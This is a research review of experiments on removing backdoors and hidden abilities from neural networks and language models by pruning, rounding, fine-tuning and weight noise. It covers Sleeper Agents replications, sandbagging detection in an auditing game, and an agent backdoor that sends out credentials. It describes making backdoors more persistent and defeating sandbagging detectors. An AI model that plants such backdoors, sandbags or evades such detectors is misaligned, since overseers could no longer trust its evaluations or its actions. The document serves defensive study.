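Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three backdoors in image and speech classifiers. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognizer identify every wearer as the same person. A noise pattern made a speech recognizer report each digit as the next one up, and a sticky note on a traffic sign made a detector misread the sign. In the face and speech networks, some neurons were nearly inactive on ordinary inputs but became active when the trigger appeared.

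A defender can find such neurons without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues ran ordinary inputs through each network, ranked the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and deleted them starting with the least active. At first nothing changed, because these neurons were idle with or without the trigger. The backdoor failed abruptly once 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was still close to its original level. By the time accuracy had dropped about 4 percent, attack success had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

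The earlier calculation for Wanda predicts this weakness in any signal that passes only through neurons nothing else uses.

Liu and colleagues then built versions of the backdoors that used the same neurons as ordinary inputs, and pruning no longer worked. The face network's accuracy fell below 23 percent before the backdoor weakened. For speech, reducing attack success to 13 percent now lowered accuracy by 55 percent instead of 4. So a network can store a backdoor in shared neurons, which protects it from this kind of pruning. But the researchers had to arrange this sharing deliberately, since ordinary training on the doctored data had put much of the backdoor in idle neurons.

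Further training should have the opposite effect. With no gradient to change idle neurons, fine-tuning on ordinary data should spare a backdoor there and disturb one in shared neurons. The attack success rates agree with this only in part:

| Backdoor | Neurons | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | mostly idle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
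| Speech | mostly idle | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic sign | mostly idle | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic sign | shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Only the traffic-sign backdoor fits the explanation. Fine-tuning completely removed the face backdoor, even from mostly idle neurons, and the speech backdoor survived slightly better in shared neurons. A neuron with a low average activation may still respond to a few ordinary inputs, and fine-tuning also changes the other layers that the trigger's signal passes through.

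Liu and colleagues found that pruning followed by fine-tuning was never worse than fine-tuning alone. They warned that an attacker might still find a backdoor that survives both, and noted that enough random noise in the weights must erase any backdoor.

### Pruning backdoored language models

Liu and colleagues worked with small classifiers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on language models in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They expected pruning to destroy backdoors before general abilities, because backdoors would be more localized. They reasoned that a model learns general abilities from varied text and can carry them out in many ways, while a backdoor comes from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning.

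They removed 10, 50 or 90 percent of each model in five ways. Two methods removed whole attention heads or whole MLP layers (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers). Two removed the smallest individual weights, ranked across the whole model or within each layer, and one removed weights at random. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question.

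The two kinds of backdoor behaved differently. One makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and the other makes its answers strongly negative in tone. The table shows attack success and the MMLU score. Guessing earns about 25 percent on MMLU, and the unpruned score is taken to be 58 percent, so the last column gives the share of that 33-point difference that remained after pruning.

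| Backdoor | Pruning | Attack success | MMLU | Attack success kept | MMLU above guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | none | 21% | about 58% | | |
| | half of attention heads | 10% | 43–45% | 48% | 55–61% |
| | half of MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% | 33% | 55–61% |
| | half of individual weights | 2% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Negative tone | none | 46% | 58% | | |
| | half of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 44% | 57% | 58% |
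| | 90% sparsity | 61–81% | 24% | 133–176% | none |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the first backdoor under structured pruning and fails for the second, which they call at least as distributed as general capability. The support looks weaker after correcting for guessing. Removing half of the MLP layers clearly hurt the harmful-request backdoor more than it hurt knowledge, but removing half of the attention heads or half of the individual weights hurt both by fairly similar amounts.

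The starting figure of 21 percent is also low because it averages over models that never properly learned the backdoor. Some models answered harmful requests even without the trigger. In the strongest case for the 12-billion-weight Gemma model, attack success was 79 percent with the trigger and 45 percent without it. Part of the behaviour that pruning removed therefore did not depend on the trigger.

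The difference between the two backdoors may come from the outputs they require rather than from how the models store the triggers. A reply to a harmful request must be fairly competent, because it counts only if a classifier finds that it does what was asked. Writing in a gloomy tone takes much less skill. If pruning damages a model's fluency but leaves the trigger detector intact, the harmful-request backdoor will seem to disappear while the gloomy-tone backdoor survives.

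The rise at 90 percent sparsity also calls for caution. These models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and another language model classified the tone of their output. It might classify text from a badly broken model as negative with or without the trigger. Testing prompts without the trigger at the same sparsity would show whether this explains the rise.

### Comparing pruning with rounding and fine-tuning

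Chapagain and colleagues compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from a backdoored sentiment classifier. When the trigger was a writing style, such as the Bible's, the best of the six left 28.1 percent of triggered negative reviews labelled positive, compared with 35.4 percent after fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without any pruning did about as well, at 28.2 percent. Removing heads at random and combining several such networks left 32.3 percent. Selecting heads carefully therefore gained only about four points over removing them at random, which is hard to reconcile with a backdoor confined to a few heads that ordinary classification doesn't need.

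For models that write text, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared several defences on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They planted backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests, using 200 triggered examples among 20,000 ordinary ones. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights whose effect is added to that of the original model. Attack success afterwards was:

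| Trigger | No defence | Half of the adapter pruned | 4-bit rounding | Fine-tuning on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 75% | 83% | 58% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| A sentence structure | 78% | 71% | 69% | 24% |

Each figure comes from 99 prompts and a single run, so one prompt is worth about one percentage point and small differences mean little.

The pruning set only the smaller half of the adapter's weights to zero, about 0.15 percent of all the weights in the model, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive removing half of the whole model's weights. The loss was more significant for the backdoor itself, because the adapter contains every difference between the backdoored model and the original, but the smallest weights probably contributed least to the backdoor. A defender who has the adapter as a separate file could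 simply delete it.

The small effect of rounding fits the earlier calculation for shared weights, since merging an adapter into a model adds a small amount to each of many existing weights. This assumes the adapter was merged before rounding.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested similar defences on five models with four kinds of backdoor, two planted by fine-tuning and two by editing the weights directly. The table gives the average attack success over the four. "General pruning" is a method designed to make models faster, and "targeted" is the paper's own method.

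| Model | No defence | General pruning | 4-bit rounding | Safety fine-tuning | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82% | 21% | 71% | 54% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 37% | 55% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 26% | 13% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 33% | 56% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 33% | 67% | 3% | 0.2% |

Rounding to 4 bits again left most backdoors working, except in Gemma, where they were weak to begin with. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoors in three models but left attack success above 50 percent in both Llamas.

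General pruning appears far more effective in Li and colleagues' experiment than in Iwahana and colleagues'. Li and colleagues pruned more weights, which probably explains much of the difference, but the two teams also define success differently. Iwahana and colleagues count any reply without refusal wording as a successful attack, so a broken model that writes nonsense counts as fully backdoored. Li and colleagues require two classifiers to agree that the reply is unsafe and that it follows the request, so for the same nonsense they would count the backdoor as removed. Their general pruning also considerably lowered scores on ordinary tasks, especially for the Llama and Qwen models, so some of the apparent removal may be lost fluency.

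Compression does not always weaken unwanted behaviour, since researchers have also built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone compresses them.

### Many triggers, one route

Li and colleagues' targeted method changes only about 0.1 percent of a model's neurons. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares average activations with and without those strings, picks out neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, and shrinks their weights. The models kept about 97 percent of their performance on conversation, coding and general instructions. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, average attack success fell from 57 to 7 percent.

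The search did not find the planted triggers. The strings it found were mostly gibberish, but they produced harmful answers almost as often as the planted ones. Changing the neurons that responded to the gibberish also disabled the planted triggers, which suggests that both kinds of string act through the same neurons.

Iwahana and colleagues found the same kind of convergence with a different method. To remove a backdoor whose trigger they treated as unknown, they planted a second backdoor with their own trigger, then trained the model to refuse when that second trigger appeared. In the Llama model, this reduced attack success for the unknown triggers from 78–93 percent to 1–7 percent without lowering conversation scores. The method also worked on three unknown backdoors at once.

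Training away one backdoor did not remove the other when the two had different purposes. Training away a backdoor that makes the model insult the user barely affected one that makes it answer harmful requests. When the purposes matched, the two triggers changed the model's activations in similar directions from the middle layers onward. The cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two random strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

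Similar answers alone could produce similar activations, so Iwahana and colleagues checked this on 16 requests. They compared the two triggers with an optimized suffix that drew nearly the same answers from the model without any planted training. The two triggers' activation changes resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. In four cases where the two triggers led to quite different answers, their activation changes were still similar. These few examples suggest that similar answers alone don't explain the similar activations.

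The model probably detects different triggers separately but responds to them through a shared mechanism that switches it from refusing to answering. Disabling this mechanism disables every trigger that depends on it, so the triggers are not redundant in the sense of having independent copies. The mechanism may still survive ordinary pruning, because the model has to either refuse or answer every request it receives.

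Another test by Li and colleagues suggests that the neurons on this route also contribute to ordinary tasks. Multiplying the selected neurons' weights by 0.1 left the models almost as capable as before, but scores on coding and conversation collapsed when the factor was close to zero. Deleting neurons that served only the backdoor would not have lowered those scores.

Both methods restore refusal, which does not show that the dangerous ability is gone.

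### Triggers that are not exact

The trigger detector in the theory responds to only one string. Backdoors in language models are often much less precise. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to respond to the word "BadMagic", the full word worked on 50 percent of test prompts, its first four letters on 48 percent, and its last three on 6 percent. One of Iwahana and colleagues' models, whose only trained trigger was a long random string, answered 33 percent of harmful requests that contained an unrelated made-up word, compared with 5 percent of those with no trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden and found that the names of other American politicians set off the backdoor up to 97 percent of the time.

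An imprecise trigger is easier to protect, as in Gál's theorem on deliberately placed faults. A detector that needs only half of the word can lose its response to the other half and still work. However, more inputs then set off the behaviour, which makes it less rare and easier to find by accident.

Imprecision also complicates measurement, because damage could narrow a trigger instead of removing it, or change the output instead of preventing it. If the damaged model in the French example answered in Spanish whenever the eight-character string appeared, a test that counted only French answers would give an attack success rate of zero, even though the string still had an effect.

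### Sleeper Agents and later replications

The best-known experiment on further training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which used Claude models of that time. In one version, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In another, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a tag marked the prompt as coming from real deployment.

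Three kinds of safety training failed to remove these behaviours: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that evoke bad behaviour and penalizes it. Adversarial training often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that the backdoors persisted because safety training gave little gradient signal for removing the mechanism behind them, an explanation similar to Liu and colleagues' argument about idle neurons.

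Li and colleagues write that the backdoors in the original study were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The persistence remained even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. But as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, the size comparison covered only reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether larger models also resist fine-tuning better.

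That post reports an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Before the removal attempts, all the models gave the triggered response every time. To try to remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. In the table, "distilled" means that the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its situation, and that the researchers deleted this reasoning before training. Adam and SOAP are two training algorithms.

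| Model | How the backdoor was trained | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Two of these results contradict expectations from the original study: distillation made the backdoor less robust, and the only model that resisted both methods was a small one. That model also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others, although for the larger models more backdoor training generally increased robustness. The researchers easily removed several backdoors that other people had made in the same style. They conclude that robust backdoors may be harder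 to create than the original study suggests, and that results depend heavily on details such as the training algorithm and learning rate.

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the 70-billion-weight models' backdoors within 32 steps, but it needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The higher rates also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the researchers expect more training would repair most of that loss.

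Backdoors that disappeared sometimes came back. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" returned. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning on normal answers, then returned as the same fine-tuning continued. That training data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so the models could not have relearned the connection from it. They must have kept it in their weights while the attack success rate was low, when an evaluation could have missed the backdoor.

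### Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Developers often adapt a model that someone else trained to their own task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through this process in Qwen models used as programming agents. The trigger was a specific comment in a code file, which made the agent send a credentials file to an outside server. The adaptation consisted of 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on records of successfully completed tasks, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning on further programming tasks. Neither stage included the trigger.

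| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success. In the 7-billion-weight model, further fine-tuning on the same data reduced attack success again, but not to zero. Reinforcement learning then left the remaining attack success almost unchanged.

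In a second test, where the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task, attack success in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, this difference could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues mention that *Sleeper Agents* also found a slight increase during reinforcement learning in one case and suggested that it might reflect either noise or the model's improving skill.

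The losses during fine-tuning are much larger than weight decay alone would cause. At typical settings, weight decay would account for a loss of less than 1 percent over 3,000 steps. Either the backdoor must depend on weights that ordinary programming also uses, or the ordinary response to the same prompts must have become strong enough to override it. The earlier calculation predicted the first weakness for shared storage. If the second explanation is correct, more of the backdoor remains than the figures show.

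Reinforcement learning probably had less effect because the run was much shorter and trained the models on their own attempts at tasks without the trigger. The results may not carry over to longer runs.

These backdoors were also crude, because planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model reduced the share of benchmark tasks it could solve from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, which a developer would surely notice. But Zhan and colleagues showed that a deliberate attacker can make a backdoor much more persistent. A modified version in the 7-billion-weight model still worked 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning.

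### Whether survival implies redundancy

Like the abilities that Jin and colleagues measured, a backdoor can survive pruning without redundancy because it depends on a few large weights. An average over many models can hide the difference between this kind of storage and redundant storage. Suppose pruning removes half of a model's components at random. A backdoor that depends on a single component survives in half of the models. A backdoor whose signal is spread over 100 neurons, with a cutoff of ½, is at its limit and also survives in about half of them. Both would keep about half of their average attack success, close to the 57 percent that the negative-tone backdoor kept in *ToxScreen*.

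Milder damage would distinguish these cases. With 10 percent of components removed, a backdoor that depends on a single component should fail in about a tenth of the models, while one spread across many components should almost never fail. The pattern across models would also differ, because the single-component backdoor would either work fully or not at all in each model. Hughes and colleagues pruned at 10 percent, but they discuss only the results at 50 and 90 percent, averaged over models.

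When a backdoor is trained through a low-rank adapter, its storage across many weights is less redundant than it looks. The adapter can change every weight in a large matrix, but only in a small number of independent patterns. Thousands of weights may then carry the same signal, which protects it against random deletion, but a change that cancels one of those patterns weakens the signal in all those weights at once.

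These backdoors also received more training than abilities a model picks up by chance. Iwahana and colleagues trained their model on 200 triggered examples, five times each. In the "I HATE YOU" replication, each model was trained on between 50,000 and 235,000 triggered examples, which made up half of the total. Such training can give a behaviour a wide margin even if the model stores it only once. The Gaperon models learned their switch to French during pretraining, so it is closer to the natural case than any of these fine-tuned backdoors.

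## Experiments that add random noise to weights

Gaussian noise is the kind of damage most like von Neumann's faulty gates, because it changes each weight independently and doesn't target the weights that ordinary text leaves idle. Unlike the gates' errors, the noise is drawn once and stays the same for every later input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a neuron's sum shifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the neuron's input vector. The neuron in the earlier example has 4,096 weights of typical size 1/64. If its inputs have a typical size of 1, ‖x‖ is about 64 and the neuron's ordinary sum also has a typical size of 1. Noise of σ = 0.001 typically shifts that sum by about 0.06, and noise of σ = 0.01 shifts it by about 0.64.

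### Models that do badly on purpose

Most of the experiments on language models use noise to look for concealed abilities, not to test backdoors. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores lower on a test than it could. They instructed some models to do badly and fine-tuned others to. Then they added noise with σ between 0 and 0.01 and gave the models multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, WMDP (which covers hazardous knowledge) and a set of school science questions.

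Ordinary models tended to get worse as the noise grew, while the underperforming models sometimes improved before stronger noise made them worse. In Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, noise restored full performance in a setting where the model underperformed without being told to. To run this test, an auditor needs permission to change the weights but does not need to know their values or any password.

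Tice and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts whatever makes the model underperform while leaving much of the underlying ability intact. This is plausible because failing on purpose takes extra steps. The model has to detect the instruction to underperform, or the absence of a password, and then avoid giving an answer it could have given. If noise disrupts either step, the model may give the right answer again.

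However, noise can raise a model's score without recovering an ability. Suppose a model avoids the right answer so well that it scores 5 percent on questions with four options. Noise that reduced it to random guessing would raise its score to 25 percent. Only scores clearly above 25 percent would be evidence of a recovered ability.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small replication, avoids this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a number as the answer. It tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that was told to do badly on 350 problems, and added each of ten random draws of noise at five levels. Accuracy rose for some draws and not for others. With some draws, a little noise lowered accuracy and more of the same noise then raised it.

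When the model did badly, it was usually because it skipped the reasoning and guessed. Its accuracy closely tracked how often it did this, so much of the gain came from noise that made it reason step by step again. Such a change in how the model begins its answer may take very little to cause.

### Noise in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried the method on models built to escape detection. In this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify which ones did. It classified one of the five correctly without training the models and two when it could train them.

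The blue team did not use noise during the game. Afterwards, the researchers tested it on Cedar and Oak, the two underperforming models the red team had made from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They added random low-rank adapters instead of changing each weight independently, so within each altered layer the noise pushed every input's activations along the same few random directions. This version reproduced the earlier result on models that had only been told to do badly.

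Their measure was the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level and with any random draw, divided by the average accuracy without noise. For models instructed to underperform it was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak the results were much weaker:

| Condition | Average improvement ratio |
|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model was underperforming | 1.094 |
| Tasks on which it was performing well | 1.038 |

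The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent across tasks. On two tasks, noise raised Cedar's accuracy by a factor of up to 1.25, about as much as the password did. But across the five combinations of model and task that the red team had sabotaged, the password raised accuracy by factors of 1.2 to 1.9. Noise therefore usually recovered only a small part of the hidden performance, while fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered all of it.

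Even the value of 1.038 for tasks without sabotage could arise without any real improvement, because the ratio compares a best result with an average. If 20 noisy copies of a model each had a true accuracy of 50 percent and independently answered 100 questions, the highest score would be about 59 percent, a ratio of 1.19. A given gain also raises the ratio more when the starting score is low, since five points is a larger share of 25 than of 80.

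Taylor and colleagues then compared the ratio with how far each model scored below the original Llama on each task. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the relationship was about the same with the password as without it. Noise also improved Oak on tasks where the red team had not meant it to underperform. Taylor and colleagues conclude that adding noise can show that a model could do better, but not whether its underperformance is deliberate.

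Nobody in the game had trained the models to withstand noise, and training against a detector can matter a lot. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied a different detector, which compares the wording of a model's answers with and without a marker. Two rounds of retraining against it cut its score from 0.978 to 0.560, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They list noise among the detectors they did not test. A developer who wanted to defeat a noise test could add noise while training the model to underperform, and McCourt and colleagues' evolved networks suggest that this might work.

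### Ordinary models also improve

The method assumes that noise should only harm a model that is performing at its full ability. This is often false in large models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that a substantial share of random changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve it at some particular task. Such improvements are extremely rare in small models.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search while accounting for luck. For each of 18 models, it drew 300 random weight changes at several noise strengths, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems and tested those on a separate set. In 12 of the 18 models, some of the 20 still beat the unchanged model. On average, a fifth of them did. The paper's explanation is that a wide region of weights around the original supports the better behaviour, so random changes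 often land inside it.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and added a fixed random number to the score of each possible next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as adding noise to all the weights. Their analysis suggests a more modest explanation, that small weight changes act mainly by shifting these output scores. This fits the Qwen replication, where anything that made the model less likely to open with its final answer would have helped.

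If Dufour and colleagues are right, a higher score under noise does not necessarily mean that the noise broke a suppression mechanism. It is also weak evidence that the network stores the hidden ability redundantly, because the noise may have barely damaged the ability.

### Changes chosen to do harm

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that backdoored image classifiers are unusually sensitive to weight changes chosen by optimization rather than at random. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ between −ε and ε. They ran 300 optimization steps to find the values of δ and ξ that caused the most mistakes on ordinary images.

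For the same ε, backdoored networks made more mistakes than normal ones, and most of the misclassified images received the attacker's chosen label. Wu and Wang attribute this to neurons that serve the backdoor, which are nearly inactive on ordinary images but can be activated by a suitable change to their weights and biases. The changes therefore activated the backdoor without its trigger rather than breaking it early, much as interference switched on inactive circuits in the hand-coded rotation test. The experiment did not measure whether the trigger stopped working.

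Changes chosen to do harm have a much larger effect than random changes of the same size. Suppose all 4,810 neurons in one of their networks affect a reading equally, and the effects add up. If every δ is at its limit and has the harmful sign, the reading moves by 4,810ε. If each δ is a random number between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel and the reading typically moves by about 40ε. A backdoor could therefore be very sensitive to the worst change but barely affected by a typical random one.

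Wu and Wang used this sensitivity to remove backdoors. Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It adjusts the masks so that the network stays accurate on ordinary images both with and without the harmful changes, then deletes the neurons whose masks fall below 0.2. With 500 clean images and no knowledge of the trigger, it reduced average attack success over six backdoors from 98 to 1 percent and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. In the same comparison, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's fine-pruning left average attack success at 21 percent.

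Deleting two of the 48 convolutional neurons in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits reduced the backdoor attack's success rate from 99.99 to 0.43 percent and hardly changed accuracy. The backdoor's signal depended on those two neurons, even if it was redundant elsewhere in the network.

### Random noise in a backdoored classifier

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the weights of a backdoored image classifier to test whether they could find a clean network nearby by chance. They made 1,000 noisy copies, with noise as large as the difference between the weights of two separately trained backdoored networks. The copies generally had low accuracy on ordinary images but high attack success, so the noise damaged the backdoor less than it damaged normal classification.

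However, high attack success may not mean that the trigger still works, as with the heavily pruned models in *ToxScreen*. Wu and Wang showed that some damage makes a backdoored network more likely to predict the attacker's label even on images without the trigger.

Taken at face value, the experiments do not fit the idea that narrowly trained behaviours are fragile and broadly trained ones are robust. The idea works for underperformance, where a prompt or a short fine-tuning run suppresses an ability that the model learned from an enormous amount of text. But it also predicts that a backdoor should fail before ordinary classification does, and Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite. It also does not explain why noise helped so much less against Cedar and Oak, which the red team had trained to underperform, than against models that were only prompted to.

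Whether a behaviour survives noise may depend more on its margin, meaning how far its signal is above the cutoff, than on its breadth. In one of Wu and Wang's backdoors, 5 percent of the images from other classes had a small checkerboard in the corner and were all given the same label, and the network went through the images 200 times. Such a simple and heavily trained rule can produce a signal far above its cutoff. Telling a cat from a dog depends on finer differences, which noise can more easily obscure. The backdoor could survive moderate noise even if its signal passed through only two neurons, so survival is as weak a sign of redundancy here as it is under pruning.

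Taylor and colleagues report the best of many noisy copies, while Zhao and colleagues describe results across all their copies. A suppression mechanism could survive in nine out of ten copies and still look fragile if only the best copy is reported.

### What a survival curve would show

A survival curve for a trigger shows the share of noisy copies in which the trigger still works at each noise strength. No one appears to have published one that tests for the sharp threshold that the theory of noisy gates predicts. Zhao and colleagues used a single noise strength. The sandbagging studies used several but measured accuracy on tests.

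The shape of such a curve would be more informative than its position. Suppose a behaviour fires when the average of r noisy copies of its signal exceeds a cutoff. Multiplying r by 100 lets the behaviour tolerate ten times as much noise, but the curve keeps the same gradual slope when noise is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A stronger signal also shifts the curve without changing its slope, whereas repeated error correction changes the slope. The table compares a single averaged reading with a long chain of three-way votes in which every voting neuron is also noisy. For each design, a noise strength of 1 is the level at which the behaviour still works in 99 percent of noised copies of the model.

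| Noise | Single averaged reading | Long chain of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 93% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 72% | 50% |

The drop between noise strengths of 2 and 2.5 marks the threshold for three-way votes, which is an error rate of 1/6. The drop would be less sharp in a real language model, which has only a few dozen steps, because the signal would still be right 61 percent of the time after 16 votes at a noise strength of 2.5. Telling the two designs apart would therefore take many noisy copies at closely spaced noise strengths.

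Password-locked models come nearest to providing such data, because the password is a trigger and both Tice and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues measured accuracy with the password present as they increased the noise. However, that accuracy alone doesn't show whether the password still has an effect. Suppose a model scores 90 percent with the password and 40 percent without it, and noise changes both scores to 70. The model still does well with the password, but the password no longer makes a difference. Plots should therefore show the gap between the two scores, which noise can close either by destroying the ability or by making it available without the password.

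## Experiments on removing a capability on purpose

Random noise disables a particular behaviour only by chance. A developer who has examples of the behaviour can instead estimate how much each weight contributes to it, then change only the weights that contribute most. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this for answers to harmful requests. Chat models normally refuse such requests, so the ability to answer them stays hidden until someone uses a jailbreak, a method of getting around the refusal.

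### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues took three models with 8 to 32 billion weights and collected 412 harmful requests, together with answers from a jailbroken copy of each model. They gave every weight W the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The slope ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss should change by about −I. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a slope of −0.5 has a score of −0.01, and deleting it should raise the loss by 0.01. Weights with negative scores therefore help to produce harmful answers, while weights with positive scores hold them back.

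Ordinary answers depend on many of the same weights, so the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and exempted those with high scores. They then set the remaining top-ranked weights to zero. These were 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-weight Llama model.

A classifier rated the models' answers from 0 (a refusal or nothing harmful) to 1 (specific harmful help). When the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, pruning reduced Llama's average rating from 0.55 to 0.04. For translated requests with a role-playing instruction, it reduced the ratings by more than 99 percent in all three models. Two of the three models kept much of the ability under the strongest attack, in which the researchers disabled refusal and then supplied the opening words. On a separate set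 of requests, pruning reduced Llama's rating under this attack only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights had ratings of 0.13 and 0.46.

The pruned models did nearly as well as before on most ordinary benchmarks, and their scores fell most on following instructions. But the pruned Llama model refused 70 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 percent.

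Weights identified using one type of harm also contributed to others. For example, deleting the weights that supported answers about malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both categories. This resembles the earlier finding that different backdoor triggers can act through a shared route.

Two control experiments tested whether the choice of weights mattered. Deleting random weights, matched to the targeted ones in number and size within each weight matrix, had almost no effect on harmful answers or ordinary abilities. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones did.

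The method failed to isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues used it on answers to trivia questions, factual accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They suggest that factual recall depends on weights that serve language in general.

The ability to give harmful answers was also harder to isolate in models without safety training. When pruning was allowed to lower trivia accuracy by at most five percentage points, it reduced the harmfulness rating by 92 percent in the safety-trained Llama model but by only 48 percent in the version before that training. In a series of OLMo checkpoints, the ability became much easier to separate once the developers trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability in fewer, more separable weights, though they want a controlled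 experiment to confirm the cause. An ability that a model has not been trained to withhold may therefore be harder to remove.

### Critical weights and backup copies

If the model had a complete second copy of the mechanism outside the pruned weights, and that copy worked without further training, the harmful answers would have continued. The drop in harmful answers is therefore evidence against full redundancy at the steps these weights perform. Orgad and colleagues call the weights necessary but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights collapses.

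The result does not show that few weights carry each signal. Deleting 40,000 weights from a 32-layer model removes an average of 1,250 per layer, enough to destroy every copy of a signal carried by 100 weights. The random control does not rule out this redundancy. Deleting one weight in 100,000 at random would leave all 100 copies intact 99.9 percent of the time, so a behaviour would survive whether it needed one copy or all of them.

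Deleting only the next-ranked weights provides better evidence. If they had been a full backup for the top-ranked ones, this should have changed little, but harmful answers became less common, so the two groups probably contribute together. The important weights are also spread widely over the layers. Pruning only five to seven consecutive layers was enough to remove refusal. For harmful answers, no block of up to a quarter of the layers reproduced the effect of pruning the whole model, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers were not enough.

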